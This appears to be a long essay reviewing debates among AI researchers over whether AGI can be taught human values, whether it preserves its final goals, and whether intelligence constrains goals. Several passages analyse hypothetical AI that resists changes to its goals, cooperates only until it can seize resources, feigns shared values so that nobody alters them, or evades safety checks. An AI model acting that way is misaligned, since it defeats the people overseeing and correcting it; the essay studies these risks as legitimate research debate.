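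Yudkowsky concluded that programmers would find it easier to make an AI unconditionally nice than to make one that becomes nice if its parents are loving but occasionally strict. A paperclip maximizer raised by loving parents would still be a paperclip maximizer. "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers," he wrote. One reader compared expecting a family to make an AI nice to expecting a forklift to get stronger when told to pump iron. When Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky answered that this would depend on how the child AI had been programmed to respond to its environment.

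What you can teach a mind depends on the mind, and the builders hardly disputed this. Wang told Muehlhauser that nobody could develop a serious theory of AGI education without understanding how the system works, which was one of his reasons for building it first. Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy partly to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to breathe in time with one another. They accepted that an AGI living in a video game or a metal body would have none of this.

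The AGI researchers designed some machinery to substitute for what a child inherits. In their plan for OpenCog, the goal system would begin with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval, and part of the perceptual system would respond to signs of other people's emotions. This machinery was crude compared with a child's. A pupil that wants approval has a reason to learn what earns approval, which may not be what is good.

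Yudkowsky's argument is weaker where he suggests that programmers would have to write each humanlike response into the machine. He pictured them coding a sullen teenager's resentment line by line. One reader objected that a general ability can be simpler than a restricted one. For example, a mind that can multiply any two numbers is probably simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. Likewise, a machine that was good at learning in general might pick up a lot of human culture without a special mechanism for each piece.

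Unconditional niceness would probably not be easier to program either, since nobody knows how to write down exactly what niceness is. A teacher can give examples instead, but a machine could learn from them what kindness is without becoming kind. A successful con artist, for example, understands trust and sympathy well but uses that understanding to cheat people. Teaching has to change the machine's goals as well as its knowledge, and whether it can do so depends on how strongly the machine resists changes to its goals.

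### Whether a machine keeps its goals

Wang told Muehlhauser that an AGI's initial goals wouldn't always be dominant. Muehlhauser agreed that its instrumental goals would change with experience. But he thought an advanced AGI would have good reason to preserve its final goals, and he quoted Bostrom's explanation that an agent is more likely to bring about what it wants now if it still wants it in the future. Similarly, a loving father would refuse a pill that would make him happily indifferent to his children, because he would judge the pill by what he cares about now. Wang ended the dialogue the next day without answering this argument.

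Wang and Bostrom disagreed partly because they sorted goals differently. Wang sorted them by where they came from, and Bostrom by whether the agent wants something for its own sake. The household robot's goal of clearing the floor is a derived goal in Wang's terms. Once the robot has forgotten why it began and wants a clear floor for its own sake, the same goal is a final goal in Bostrom's terms. The change Wang considered inevitable was therefore a change in final goals, which Bostrom's agent has a reason to prevent.

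An agent can have a reason to prevent something and still be unable to do so. The robot's goals drift because it can't store the history of every goal or foresee where each new one will lead, not because it decides to let them. But people have limited minds too, and they still write constitutions and take vows to bind their future selves. A machine might protect a short list of goals using almost no memory. The difficult part would be ensuring that the list still governed what the machine did in situations nobody had thought of, and Wang's point about insufficient knowledge applies there to the machine as much as to its designers.

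If Muehlhauser's view holds from the moment the machine starts running, teaching can improve its skills and its knowledge of people but can't give it new final goals. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips would treat lessons in kindness as information about what humans reward and punish. It would behave kindly as long as that helped it make paperclips. The designers would therefore have to get the machine's final goals right before the first lesson.

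If Wang's view holds throughout the machine's life, teaching has much more power. A system that began with paperclips as its goal might learn that kind behaviour wins cooperation, derive the goal of being kind, and keep that goal after forgetting where it came from. But its experiences after the teaching ends can change it in the same way. If a well-taught AGI has a 1% chance each year of losing its good values, it has about a 60% chance of keeping them for 50 years. If engineers copy its memory into a thousand machines that then have separate experiences, around ten of them will lose their good values in the first year. People would have to supervise and re-educate the machines indefinitely.

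Both men may also have been right, but about different periods. Muehlhauser was talking about advanced AGIs, while Wang expected teaching to matter most in a system's early years. A system might start out too ignorant to protect its goals and become very good at protecting them as it matured. This would suit its builders best, because they could shape its values early and then rely on it to keep them. But they would need to know when the change was coming and finish teaching before then, because the system would also protect any mistakes in those values.

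Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have explicit top goals that stayed relatively stable, but also to keep improving its understanding of what those goals meant. They thought it would help stability to embed each goal in a network of related concepts, so that the rest of the network would still have a similar influence if the goal disappeared. Yet the last ethical stage they reproduce in the same paper includes being open to changing one's deepest ethical beliefs. An AGI could keep the goal of helping people while revising what it took "helping" to mean. Goertzel and Pitt didn't explain how its teachers would tell whether it had reached a wiser understanding of the goal or replaced it with another.

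## Whether intelligence limits the goals a machine can have

A teacher's mistakes would matter less if intelligence steered a machine away from absurd or cruel goals. Several AGI researchers thought it would. Some argued that a highly intelligent machine with an absurd goal couldn't exist, while others accepted that it could but thought anyone was unlikely to build one.

The claim that strange minds are possible needs different evidence from the claim that people will build them. Someone could train for ten years as a surgeon purely to count the tiles in operating theatres, but a hospital hiring surgeons can ignore this possibility because we know roughly why people become surgeons. The AGI researchers' objection needs only a similarly modest claim. It accepts that strange minds are possible, since it would be unnecessary otherwise, but denies that people will build them.

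### The Mickey Mouse machine

Goertzel doubted that anyone could obtain enough computing power for a superintelligence bent on turning all matter into Mickey Mouse shapes. He also doubted that it would keep such a goal, because he expected a mind that revises its goals through experience to end up with a less stupid one.

In April 2012 Muehlhauser recommended Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, and asked which parts of it failed to persuade Goertzel. In the second part of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel, Goertzel began his answer with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He said that it might be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which holds that in the actual world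 different levels of intelligence go with different probability distributions over final goals. If G is a goal and I is a level of intelligence, the two theses say roughly this:

- Orthogonality: for almost every pair of G and I, a mind with both is possible.
- Interdependency: P(G given I) changes as I changes.

Both can be true, since the Mickey Mouse goal might occur in one simple program in a thousand and one superintelligence in a billion. But the Interdependency Thesis doesn't specify which goals become rarer, and it would be equally true if intelligence made machines more ruthless. Goertzel therefore needed a separate reason to think that intelligence makes stupid goals rarer.

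Bostrom remarked that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel complained that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He argued that calculating pi is too simple to require superintelligence, so a machine with that goal would very likely have it "subverted" once it was connected to the real world, and would pursue something less idiotic.

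One reader answered that people already devote their lives to pi, looking for patterns in its digits, proving theorems about it and building supercomputers to calculate more of it. This is a good reply to the claim that the goal of calculating pi leaves a superintelligence nothing to do, since a machine with that goal can always use a better computer. But it doesn't show that the goal would last, because people who love pi have other interests too.

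Muehlhauser's more important question was why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid. A machine judges its plans by the goals it has, so one whose goal is to make Mickey Mouse shapes would consider making them an excellent idea. Goertzel replied that it might not be useful to describe a superhuman mind as optimizing anything. He compared people who think of it that way to a dog that thinks of a human as an "eating and mating power". That is a fair warning, but it also counts against his own prediction, because if we understand a superhuman mind as poorly as a dog understands a human, we can't know that its goals will be sensible.

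Wang's theory of derived goals would explain how a machine could lose its original goal, but not why the new goal would be wiser, since the machine might drift from one foolish goal to another.

Another reader suggested that if somebody built an AI with a silly goal, its makers or the government might shut it down, and better-organised projects that provided useful services would overtake it. This is the builders' objection in its simplest form, because it depends on what people will pay for and tolerate. It therefore gives little assurance that the goals of successful AIs would be good ones. A later comment predicted that we probably wouldn't get a universe full of paperclips, but might get one full of money, extraordinary stock prices or high national security.

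There is also a technical reason to doubt that anyone will build a Mickey Mouse machine. One commenter pointed out that no sensor reports the number of paperclips in the universe. A machine told to maximize paperclips might be satisfied with putting one in a box of mirrors. If so, it is hard to give a machine any goal that refers to the real world. This makes the classic disasters harder to produce, but it also makes it hard to build a machine that cares about people's welfare rather than about signals that people are well.

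The two men also disagreed about instrumental goals. Goertzel granted that certain means, such as more resources, would help with a wide range of goals. He denied that the AGIs people build would therefore pursue them, an inference he thought assumed something like natural selection rather than careful engineering. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system makes plans, and that a superhuman one would get around any hard-wired rule that obstructed them. So Goertzel expected intelligence to influence a machine's final goals but not to dictate its means. Muehlhauser expected it to push very different machines towards the same means without changing their final goals.

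At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said that reason was "far weaker than intuition" on both sides, which is a fair account of what either man had shown. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully defend only the claim that it *might*. He thought the Institute, likewise, had an intuition that doom was nearly certain but could fully defend only the claim that it was possible.

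### Compassion in mammals

By 2025 Goertzel thought he had better evidence. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he again accepted that one could "in theory" pair an arbitrarily intelligent mind with an arbitrarily stupid value system, but he said that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. He said mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more compassion and warmth. He added that humans usually have broader compassion than other mammals because greater intelligence helps us empathize with creatures unlike ourselves.

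Intelligent animals do often show warmth towards one another, but intelligence may not be the cause. Mammals feed their young on milk, so natural selection has favoured mothers that stay close to their offspring and respond to their distress. Octopuses are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and sometimes eat one another. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally intelligent, yet chimpanzees kill each other far more often. These comparisons suggest that family and social life explain much of the warmth, and an AGI would have neither unless somebody supplied a substitute.

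Goertzel's point about humans is stronger. A creature that already cares about others can use its intelligence to work out that a pig feels pain, and then care about pigs. But intelligence also helps people who don't care about pigs run more efficient factory farms. Intelligence seems to extend existing concern rather than create it, so the AGI researchers would still have to give the machine some concern by design or teaching.

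He also argued that we can meaningfully influence language models' behaviour through training, and that this hints that value learning is tractable. But this is weak evidence for a link between intelligence and values. If developers can change a model's values without much changing its intelligence, the two vary independently to that extent, as Bostrom said they could.

### Whether intelligence favours cooperation

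Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligence favours cooperation. Other agents can help with nearly any goal, and they are more willing to help someone who treats them well, so a machine that thinks far enough ahead has a selfish reason to behave decently. A reader of Goertzel's dialogue similarly argued that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems and that game theory explains why.

A small invented example shows when this works. A machine deals repeatedly with a human community, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another, which makes five rounds on average. The machine has three prospects:

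| What the machine does | Points it can expect |
|---|---|
| Cooperates, earning 3 points every round | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Cheats once for 5 points, then earns 1 a round because nobody trusts it | 5 + (1 × 4) = 9 |
| Cheats once for 5 points, then takes 4 a round by force | 5 + (4 × 4) = 21 |

Cooperating with people is a machine's best policy as long as they can withhold something it needs. Once it can take what it wants, cheating is better, and a machine with more foresight will see this more clearly. The Institute was worried about machines with this kind of power. Several such machines might well cooperate with each other, but they could leave people out, as farmers cooperate with other farmers and not with cows.

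Waser's argument also concerns a machine's behaviour rather than its final goals. A Mickey Mouse machine could be a pleasant trading partner for decades while it collected materials. The argument therefore doesn't make such a machine impossible or even unlikely. It gives a reason to expect the machine to behave well for a time, and it helps the builders' objection only if builders can ensure that their machines continue to need us.

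### Learning human values and wanting to satisfy them

Hibbard's argument began with a dispute over Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose goal depends on a neural network that has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might work well during development but, once superintelligent, fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces because the network classified them as smiles. In a 2006 reply that Loosemore quotes, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one.

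The story doesn't need that assumption. The part of the machine that makes plans may be far more intelligent than the network that scores outcomes. The planner could correctly distinguish a molecule from a person and still produce molecules, because they get a high score. Yudkowsky added in 2011 that even a network that excluded every fake face would only lead the AI to produce as many real smiling faces as it could, which isn't what anyone wants either.

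Hibbard made a better argument in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser. He said that people are good at learning what others value if they spend a long time close to them, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same. He also said that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser generally agreed but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn our values and act on them to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

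He illustrated this with the Golem Genie, which Muehlhauser and Helm used in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a utility function to enforce throughout the universe. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent one anybody utters. Either way, it will never reconsider. If you ask it to maximize pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly reliving the most pleasurable experience possible.

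Hibbard replied that this isn't what reasonable people value, so an AI with an accurate model of human values wouldn't do it. He agreed that any summary of human values a person could write would be wrong, and thought this was a reason to let machines learn those values. He compared this to language. Linguists spent generations writing rules, and programs based on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real speech and writing did better.

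He admitted that turning learned values into a utility function would be tricky. A person's preferences can be inconsistent and can change with experience or propaganda, and different people want different things. Some groups want to destroy other groups, and he thought designers might have to remove such wishes by "semantic surgery" on the values they put into the AI. But he argued that nearly everyone regards human extinction as about the worst thing that could happen, so any adequate way of combining our values should rule it out.

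Muehlhauser objected that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that a few philosophers would prefer a painless end to humanity because it would end suffering. He also asked whether "human" would include someone whose mind had been heavily enhanced by computers, or a copy of a brain running on a computer. If the definition were slightly wrong, an AI could keep "humans" alive without keeping us alive.

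Hibbard was right that philosophers who welcome extinction don't represent most people, and that an AI wouldn't need a perfect account of human values to see that killing everyone is bad. But his argument assumes the machine is already trying to satisfy the values it has learned. One reader pointed out that a machine with some other goal might learn those values just as thoroughly in order to manipulate us. Hibbard conceded that he had no proof of a solution and that his confidence came from intuition.

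He claimed that sensible engineers, once they had intelligent machines, could use them to learn human values, though he never denied that an indifferent superintelligence was possible. His claim is part of the builders' objection. It also raises a problem of timing, because somebody has to run the intelligent learner before anyone has given it good values. That may be safe if the machine only answers questions, but it is much more dangerous if the machine is already acting on goals of its own.

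### Knowing what people meant

Loosemore went further than the others. In November 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that a powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical in the brain's reward system. Loosemore replied that month, in an article for IEET, that a machine so confused about pleasure would be confused about everything else. It might destroy its own circuits or point a weapon the wrong way round, he argued, and would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

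Rob Bensinger, a writer on LessWrong, replied in September 2013 that Loosemore had overlooked the possibility that the machine knows what we meant and doesn't care. A superintelligence would understand human wishes very well, he argued, but its goals are separate from its understanding of the world, so knowing what we want gives it no reason to want the same.

Bensinger's main argument concerned the order of events:

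1. Programmers write the first version of the AI, the *seed*, before it is clever enough to understand human values.
2. The seed's goals determine how it rewrites itself as it becomes more intelligent.
3. The resulting superintelligence could explain exactly where the programmers went wrong, but it acts on the goals it inherited from their mistake.

Programmers can't escape this by telling the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough. They would have to code that instruction too, with some test for what counts as "friendly", and the seed would aim at whatever the test measured. Bensinger said that if they made an AI care about their real intentions, they would have solved the problem of Friendly AI rather than avoided it.

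This argument refutes the claim that an intelligent but uncaring machine is impossible. It is weaker as a prediction, because it depends on two assumptions about design: that programmers write a goal separately, and that the machine keeps that goal while everything else about it improves. Loosemore disputed these assumptions.

Loosemore complained that Bensinger was answering a claim Loosemore hadn't made. In his restatement, an AI has some goal code and describes in words the class of results the code is meant to produce. The programmers compare the two and everything looks fine. Later, the code recommends an action that violates every part of the description. Loosemore thought any competent designer would make the AI check its plans against the description and shut down the code if they conflicted.

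One reader replied that such an AI had always had a different goal from the one described, that its actions fitted that goal perfectly, and that it would get around any safety check in its way. Loosemore answered that the check was part of the goal, so the AI would want to perform it. The reader said that giving the AI such a goal was the hard part, and that Loosemore was assuming it had already been done.

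Another reader described a robot whose goal is to fetch a banana from behind some guards. With no special powers, it persuades the guards to hand the banana over or buys it from them, but if it has a plasma cannon, it shoots them. The goal is the same in both cases and only the available means differ, even though the two plans look sharply inconsistent. The description of the goal that everybody accepted while the robot was weak may never have mentioned the guards.

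### The doctrine of logical infallibility

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore gave the alleged fault a name. An AI follows the "doctrine of logical infallibility" if it treats its conclusions as final and can't consider, even when faced with contrary evidence, that its own reasoning has gone wrong. He called the AI with the drip the Maverick Nanny and argued roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI knows that it can make mistakes. Its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short.
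2. The programmers tell it that the drip plan is the result of such a mistake.
3. It carries on, so it is acting as if it couldn't be mistaken.
4. It therefore knows that it is fallible and behaves as if it weren't, which is a contradiction.
5. No coherent intelligence could tolerate a contradiction that large.

Loosemore extended the argument in 2015 in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper. He argued that a machine that dismisses overwhelming evidence that it is wrong about the drip would presumably have dismissed such evidence throughout its "childhood", and he asked how it could then have become superintelligent.

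The argument fails at the third step. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply on LessWrong, explains that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario listens to the protests and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but nobody programmed it to want what they want.

Loosemore treated two kinds of error as one. If the programmers prove to the Nanny that a drip makes people miserable, it has a reason to change its plan, because the plan won't achieve its goal. But it can accept proof that a drip isn't what they meant by happiness and still carry out the plan. We do something similar when we drink diet cola. Natural selection gave us a taste for sweetness because sugar kept our ancestors alive, but learning this doesn't make us feel we ought to prefer sugar.

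The same distinction answers the point about childhood. Factual errors get in the way of any goal, so a young AI would correct them and become more capable. It could do this for years without having a reason to correct its goal.

A reader of the 2015 version of Loosemore's essay asked why a machine programmed to maximize the definition of benevolence in its code would change itself to maximize what people really mean by the word. Loosemore replied that he had been using "benevolence" in its normal sense and that the gap between the code and normal usage was the subject of his essay. He said the reader was repeating the standard argument that the essay had demolished. But he didn't explain why the gap would lead the machine to change its goal.

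Loosemore's better answer, elsewhere in the essay, was "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such checking an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they were always satisfied. Loosemore asked why it would do that before checking whether they minded. He accused Yudkowsky of ranking efficiency above every other instruction without saying so, when designers could easily put it near the bottom.

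The two sides were describing different machines. An AI that maximizes approval has a reason to manufacture it, while an AI that needs approval before each action must ask before doing the rewiring. Loosemore's version is clearly safer, and it shows that the disaster depends on the design. But the AI must still recognise which actions need permission and describe them honestly, and a rule that makes it do both reliably may be harder to write than he suggested.

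### Many weak constraints

Loosemore blamed the disaster stories on one family of designs, which he called Canonical Logical AI. In these systems, each symbol stands for something definite in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements. A separate goal system scores possible states of the world and seeks the highest score, so one badly written goal can lead to disaster.

He preferred a design he called *swarm relaxation*. The system contains many small elements, most of which needn't stand for anything in particular. Weak constraints connect them, and each element keeps adjusting to satisfy as many of its constraints as it can, until the system settles. Motivation works the same way as thought, so no single statement of a goal decides what the system does.

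Suppose such a system is considering the drip, and scores it with these made-up numbers. It gives the plan 10 points for raising measured happiness, then subtracts points because people are begging it to stop (−4), the plan would end family life (−3), nobody could undo it (−3) and the programmers say they meant something else (−4). The total is −4, so the system rejects the plan, whereas a machine that looked only at measured happiness would go ahead.

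This is an attractive way to build a mind, and it would probably prevent many crude mistakes. But the result depends on how strong each constraint is. If measured happiness counted for 20 points, the total would be +6 and the system would put everyone on the drip. Somebody still has to give the system the right constraints in roughly the right proportions, or teach it to acquire them.

Nor is relaxation entirely different from maximizing a score. In the simplest networks of this type, each element is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every pair has a two-way connection of some strength w, positive if the two should agree and negative if they should differ. One can then define:

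harmony = the sum, over all connected pairs, of w × (state of one element) × (state of the other)

If the elements update one at a time, and each changes only when doing so better satisfies its own constraints, every change raises the harmony. The network therefore moves towards high harmony even though nobody has written down a goal. Loosemore had more complicated elements in mind, and a formula like this may not describe them. But a system without an explicit goal may still be pursuing something, and it can be harder for people to find out what.

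As evidence, he half-jokingly counted no Canonical Logical AIs at or near human level and about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, meaning people. In the longer version, he acknowledged that nobody had built an artificial swarm relaxation intelligence. Still, people show that this kind of mind can be highly intelligent without being a single-minded maximizer, and that it can be cruel, as human tyrants have been.

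Loosemore predicted that a Canonical Logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system. In the 2014 abstract, the AI makes itself "safe", while in the 2015 abstract it becomes less unstable and "(probably) safer". Neither conclusion follows, because an AI could adopt a more flexible way of reasoning and use it to pursue B001.

If literal-mindedness stopped machines from becoming capable, we shouldn't see much of it in capable systems. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes literal-minded “genies” as an engineering problem now that people are giving AI access to their inboxes, bank accounts and physical infrastructure. This counts against Loosemore's claim that such machines would be too confused to matter. But the essay also notes that there is no agreed way to measure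 how genie-like a system is. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the problem shrinks as systems become more intelligent, as both Loosemore and Goertzel would predict.

Loosemore claims that an intelligent Maverick Nanny is incoherent, and therefore impossible. That claim fails, but his claim about which designs engineers are likely to build could still be true. He said that no AI builder he had talked to would ever use a stack of goals under a utility function in a real system, and that Goertzel was among those who accepted his paper's logic. One of his defenders compared an AI that understands happiness everywhere except in its own goals to a car whose wheels fall off when you press a button on the dashboard. Somebody could build it, but it would take extra work and nobody would have a reason to.

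The reply was that connecting a machine's goals to its knowledge isn't enough. The machine may have several concepts close to "happiness", including what people say makes them happy, what makes them smile and what they would choose after careful thought. Its designers would still have to make sure its goal used the one they meant.

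## Why a human-like, well-taught machine might still be dangerous

*[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* is mainly about the problem of making sure that a machine's goal uses the right concept of happiness and not a similar one. Kaj Sotala, who was working for the Singularity Institute, posted it on LessWrong in March 2012. He argued that even the human-like, carefully raised AGI that Goertzel had described to Muehlhauser would probably turn out unfriendly.

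### The eight premises

Sotala numbered his premises from 0 to 7:

- **Premise 0.** At some point people will no longer control the AGI's goals and behaviour.
- **Premise 1.** It makes no difference that the AGI understands what we wanted unless that understanding guides its actions in the right way.
- **Premise 2.** To give it an understanding that does guide its actions, we need some way of defining our intentions.
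- **Premise 3.** We also need to define the concepts that make up those intentions.
- **Premise 4.** The AGI may exploit any difference between its version of a concept and ours, probably with catastrophic results.
- **Premise 5.** Common-sense concepts are complicated and leave a lot open, and most of them have no fully satisfactory definition.
- **Premise 6.** Even an AGI that seemed to have learned our concepts would most likely have learned them wrongly, because it lacks human inductive biases.
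- **Premise 7.** Its concepts will probably be opaque, so nobody can verify them properly.

Loss of control comes first because mistakes that people can still correct are usually small. Premise 1 is that a machine can know what we want without caring about it.

Premises 2, 3 and 5 describe a task that keeps growing. Suppose the intention is "don't harm people". A surgeon cuts people open and a dentist hurts them, so "harm" needs exceptions, and the exceptions use words such as "consent" and "benefit" that are no easier to define. Goertzel and Wang would reply that a teacher gives a child examples of these words instead of definitions.

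Premise 6 is the answer to that reply. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to generalise from examples in one way rather than another. When a parent points at a rabbit and says "rabbit", the child assumes the word means the whole animal. The word could equally mean the ears, or any animal on grass, but the parent never has to rule these out because the child doesn't consider them. A machine might consider them, and it couldn't tell from the examples alone which meaning was intended. Sotala argued that records of human behaviour fit many different models of human concepts, and that people don't understand their own concepts well enough to say which model is right.

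By premise 7, the teachers can't read the AGI's concepts off its memory, so they have to infer them from what it does, just as the AGI had to infer theirs.

Sotala concluded that subtle differences between human and machine concepts are unavoidable and will quickly lead to drastic ones. But people's concepts also differ subtly, and this seldom ends in disaster. Two doctors can disagree about what health is and both run good hospitals. Premise 4 therefore requires both a difference in concepts and a machine that searches hard enough to find the cases where the difference matters.

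### Concepts learned almost correctly

Sotala gave the example of an AGI that has nearly all its concepts right but defines "time" differently, and wrote that it might end up destroying humanity. In an invented case of this, engineers give an AGI the goal that people should be safe "at all times" and train it on sensor readings taken every second. The AGI learns that "at all times" means "at every reading", and the two meanings agree perfectly during training. Once the AGI controls the sensors, it can satisfy its goal by taking no more readings, and then it has no reason to keep anyone safe.

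The more familiar case is Yudkowsky's story of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He was replying to a 2001 proposal by Hibbard, which he quotes in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and engineers to build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In the version of the story in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the young AI makes real people smile, so experiments seem to confirm that the method works. This is a difficulty for Goertzel's plan to experiment on early systems.

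Some simple arithmetic shows why better search makes a small error worse. Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, and its concept of happiness rates all but ten of them correctly. The ten are terrible, but the AI rates them above everything else. How likely it is to pick one depends on how many plans it considers before taking the highest-rated:

| Plans considered, chosen at random | Chance of picking a terrible plan |
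|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The concept is the same in every row. A teacher who checked the AI's ratings on 1,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The example assumes the errors are overestimates. If the AI underrated ten good plans instead, it would miss a few opportunities and nobody would be hurt. The example also assumes the AI would act on a plan quite unlike anything its teachers have rated, though designers could make it ask first, as Loosemore suggested. But premise 4 doesn't require every error to be dangerous. Among many errors, a powerful search will tend to find the ones that make a plan look better than it is.

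### What readers objected to

One reader, with the outlook of a theoretical computer scientist, found the draft fuzzy. The reader thought that numbering the paragraphs made an informal discussion look rigorous, and that the AGI seemed like an undefined magical creature. The reader wanted the draft to begin by stating an AGI's properties, but admitted to having no good way of turning informal human intentions into a formal specification. The definition matters to the argument because Premise 4 is plausible for a machine that searches a million plans for the highest rating, but much less so for one that mostly imitates its teachers.

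Another reader, XiXiDu, played critic to help Sotala improve the draft. XiXiDu said the draft seemed to assume an AGI with a rigid utility function, and asked why such a machine wouldn't interpret a vague goal like "Make people happy" as its makers most probably meant it. On this view, any highly capable AGI has a basic drive to act *correctly*.

Sotala answered that he was trying to assume nothing about how the AGI makes decisions. It could have a utility function, or human-like instincts that pull it in different directions. He agreed that the draft should make this clear. He also said that an AGI is its programming and doesn't read or interpret it, just as people get hungry without first working out what purpose hunger evolved to serve. He added that if he turned out to be a robot built by a scientist for the scientist's own purposes, he wouldn't want to rewrite himself to share those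 purposes.

XiXiDu thought a better comparison was a person trying to live by God's law, since a new AGI wouldn't have a lifetime of its own values to defend. But a believer who studies God's law already wants to obey God. Somebody would have to give the machine a similar wish to follow its makers' intentions, and by Sotala's argument, that wish would be made of concepts the machine might learn wrongly.

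XiXiDu's best evidence was existing software. Speech recognition worked reasonably well without understanding anything, IBM's Watson answered quiz questions, and Google Maps didn't misunderstand "Take me to McDonald's". Another reader replied that a human travel agent would do much better and that many of Watson's answers were bizarre. Sotala didn't respond to this round of objections, explaining that the Institute was paying him to work on other things.

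The examples show that software can serve people well without sharing their concepts exactly. But Google Maps only chooses a route, and the driver can see the road and ignore the directions. Sotala's argument is about what happens once nobody can check the software's choices and reject them.

Another objection came from a reader who imagined a machine that only models the world and makes predictions, with no motives and no means of acting. Someone replied that a person with such a predictor would be too powerful to steer, because the person wouldn't understand the details of the futures it described. Another asked whether that was also true of a person with Google. Either way, Goertzel wanted to raise a different kind of machine.

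### Sotala's change of mind

Three years later Sotala withdrew the strong form of his conclusion. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) distinguished two claims that he thought the Institute had conflated. The *Indifference Thesis* is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, because it doesn't care about some of the things we care about. He thought most people would accept this, since humans destroy animal habitats without hating the animals. The *Difficulty Thesis* is that even people who take strong precautions may fail to make an AI care about human values in the right way.

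He now defended only a weak version of the Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He had changed his mind because machines were learning concepts better than he had expected. A program that learned to judge whether English sentences were valid would, as a side effect, build an internal picture of many regularities in the world. This counts against premises 5 and 6, because if a fairly simple learning method can pick up complicated, context-dependent concepts, their complexity is no longer a good reason to expect failure.

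His estimate of the danger fell accordingly. He wrote that the Institute's earlier work, including his own, had implied that even all of humanity's brightest minds would very probably fail. He now thought that if some of them worked on the problem cautiously, they would "probably be able to crack it". He still wanted that work done, but he no longer thought disaster was nearly certain, which was the view Goertzel had complained about.

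He described three ways a taught machine might still go wrong. It might become a genius so fast that it still had a toddler's morals. It might pretend to share our values so that nobody would change its real ones. Or values might have so many "degrees of freedom" that an AI could learn them, show them convincingly in tests, and then, once it became superhuman, extend them in a way we would hate.

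Sotala contrasted this last possibility with Goertzel's *Value Learning Thesis*. The thesis assumes that a system grows gradually from below human-level intelligence to human level, that people teach it human values consistently and thoroughly in real situations, and that it generally has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel held that under these conditions the system will very probably act on human values when it reaches human level.

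The two theses can both be true, although Sotala called them basically opposite. Goertzel's stops at human-level intelligence, while Sotala worries about what happens above it. The condition on spare computing power is also a sensible safeguard, because a system without any would find it hard to plan an elaborate deception. Teachers would lose that safeguard when the system acquired more hardware.

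Sotala suggested some reasons why an AI might extend human values differently from us. One was that people may have private information about each other. He had talked to someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum who was socially successful, even charismatic, but had believed until a rather late age that crying was a deliberate strategy for getting sympathy. They only realised that other people's pain was genuine when a partner wept in their arms. Goertzel had mentioned mirror neurons, brain cells that may help people copy others' mental states. Sotala agreed that an AI might need something similar, but he worried more about other such features that we take so much for granted that we wouldn't think to build them in.

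Another reason came from Eric L., a reader of Goertzel's, who thought that shared needs keep values from diverging. Many people have some sympathy for cows, but they enjoy meat, which slows any change in their views about animals. An AGI doesn't eat, so it might start with our opinion of cows and quickly come to value a cow's life as highly as a human's. It might change its views on energy policy more slowly than we would, because it needs electricity.

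The builders face a serious difficulty. A roughly human-like architecture copies how people think, but if Eric L. was right, people's needs do much to keep their values human.

### Whether losing one value ruins the rest

Sotala's original pessimism rested on two older claims, that human values are *complex*, meaning no short program could state them, and that they are *fragile*, meaning that leaving out even one could ruin the future. Supporters compare fragility to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like the person you wanted.

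In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, presented at the AGI researchers' own conference, Yudkowsky (2011) argued that the problem of Friendly AI has a solution, though not a simple one, and that a wise strategy would start with detailed learning of human values. This position is closer to Hibbard's and Goertzel's than one might expect. A commenter quoted under the LessWrong post *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because nobody was seriously proposing a trivial goal system, and even Hibbard had something complex in mind when he talked about keeping people happy.

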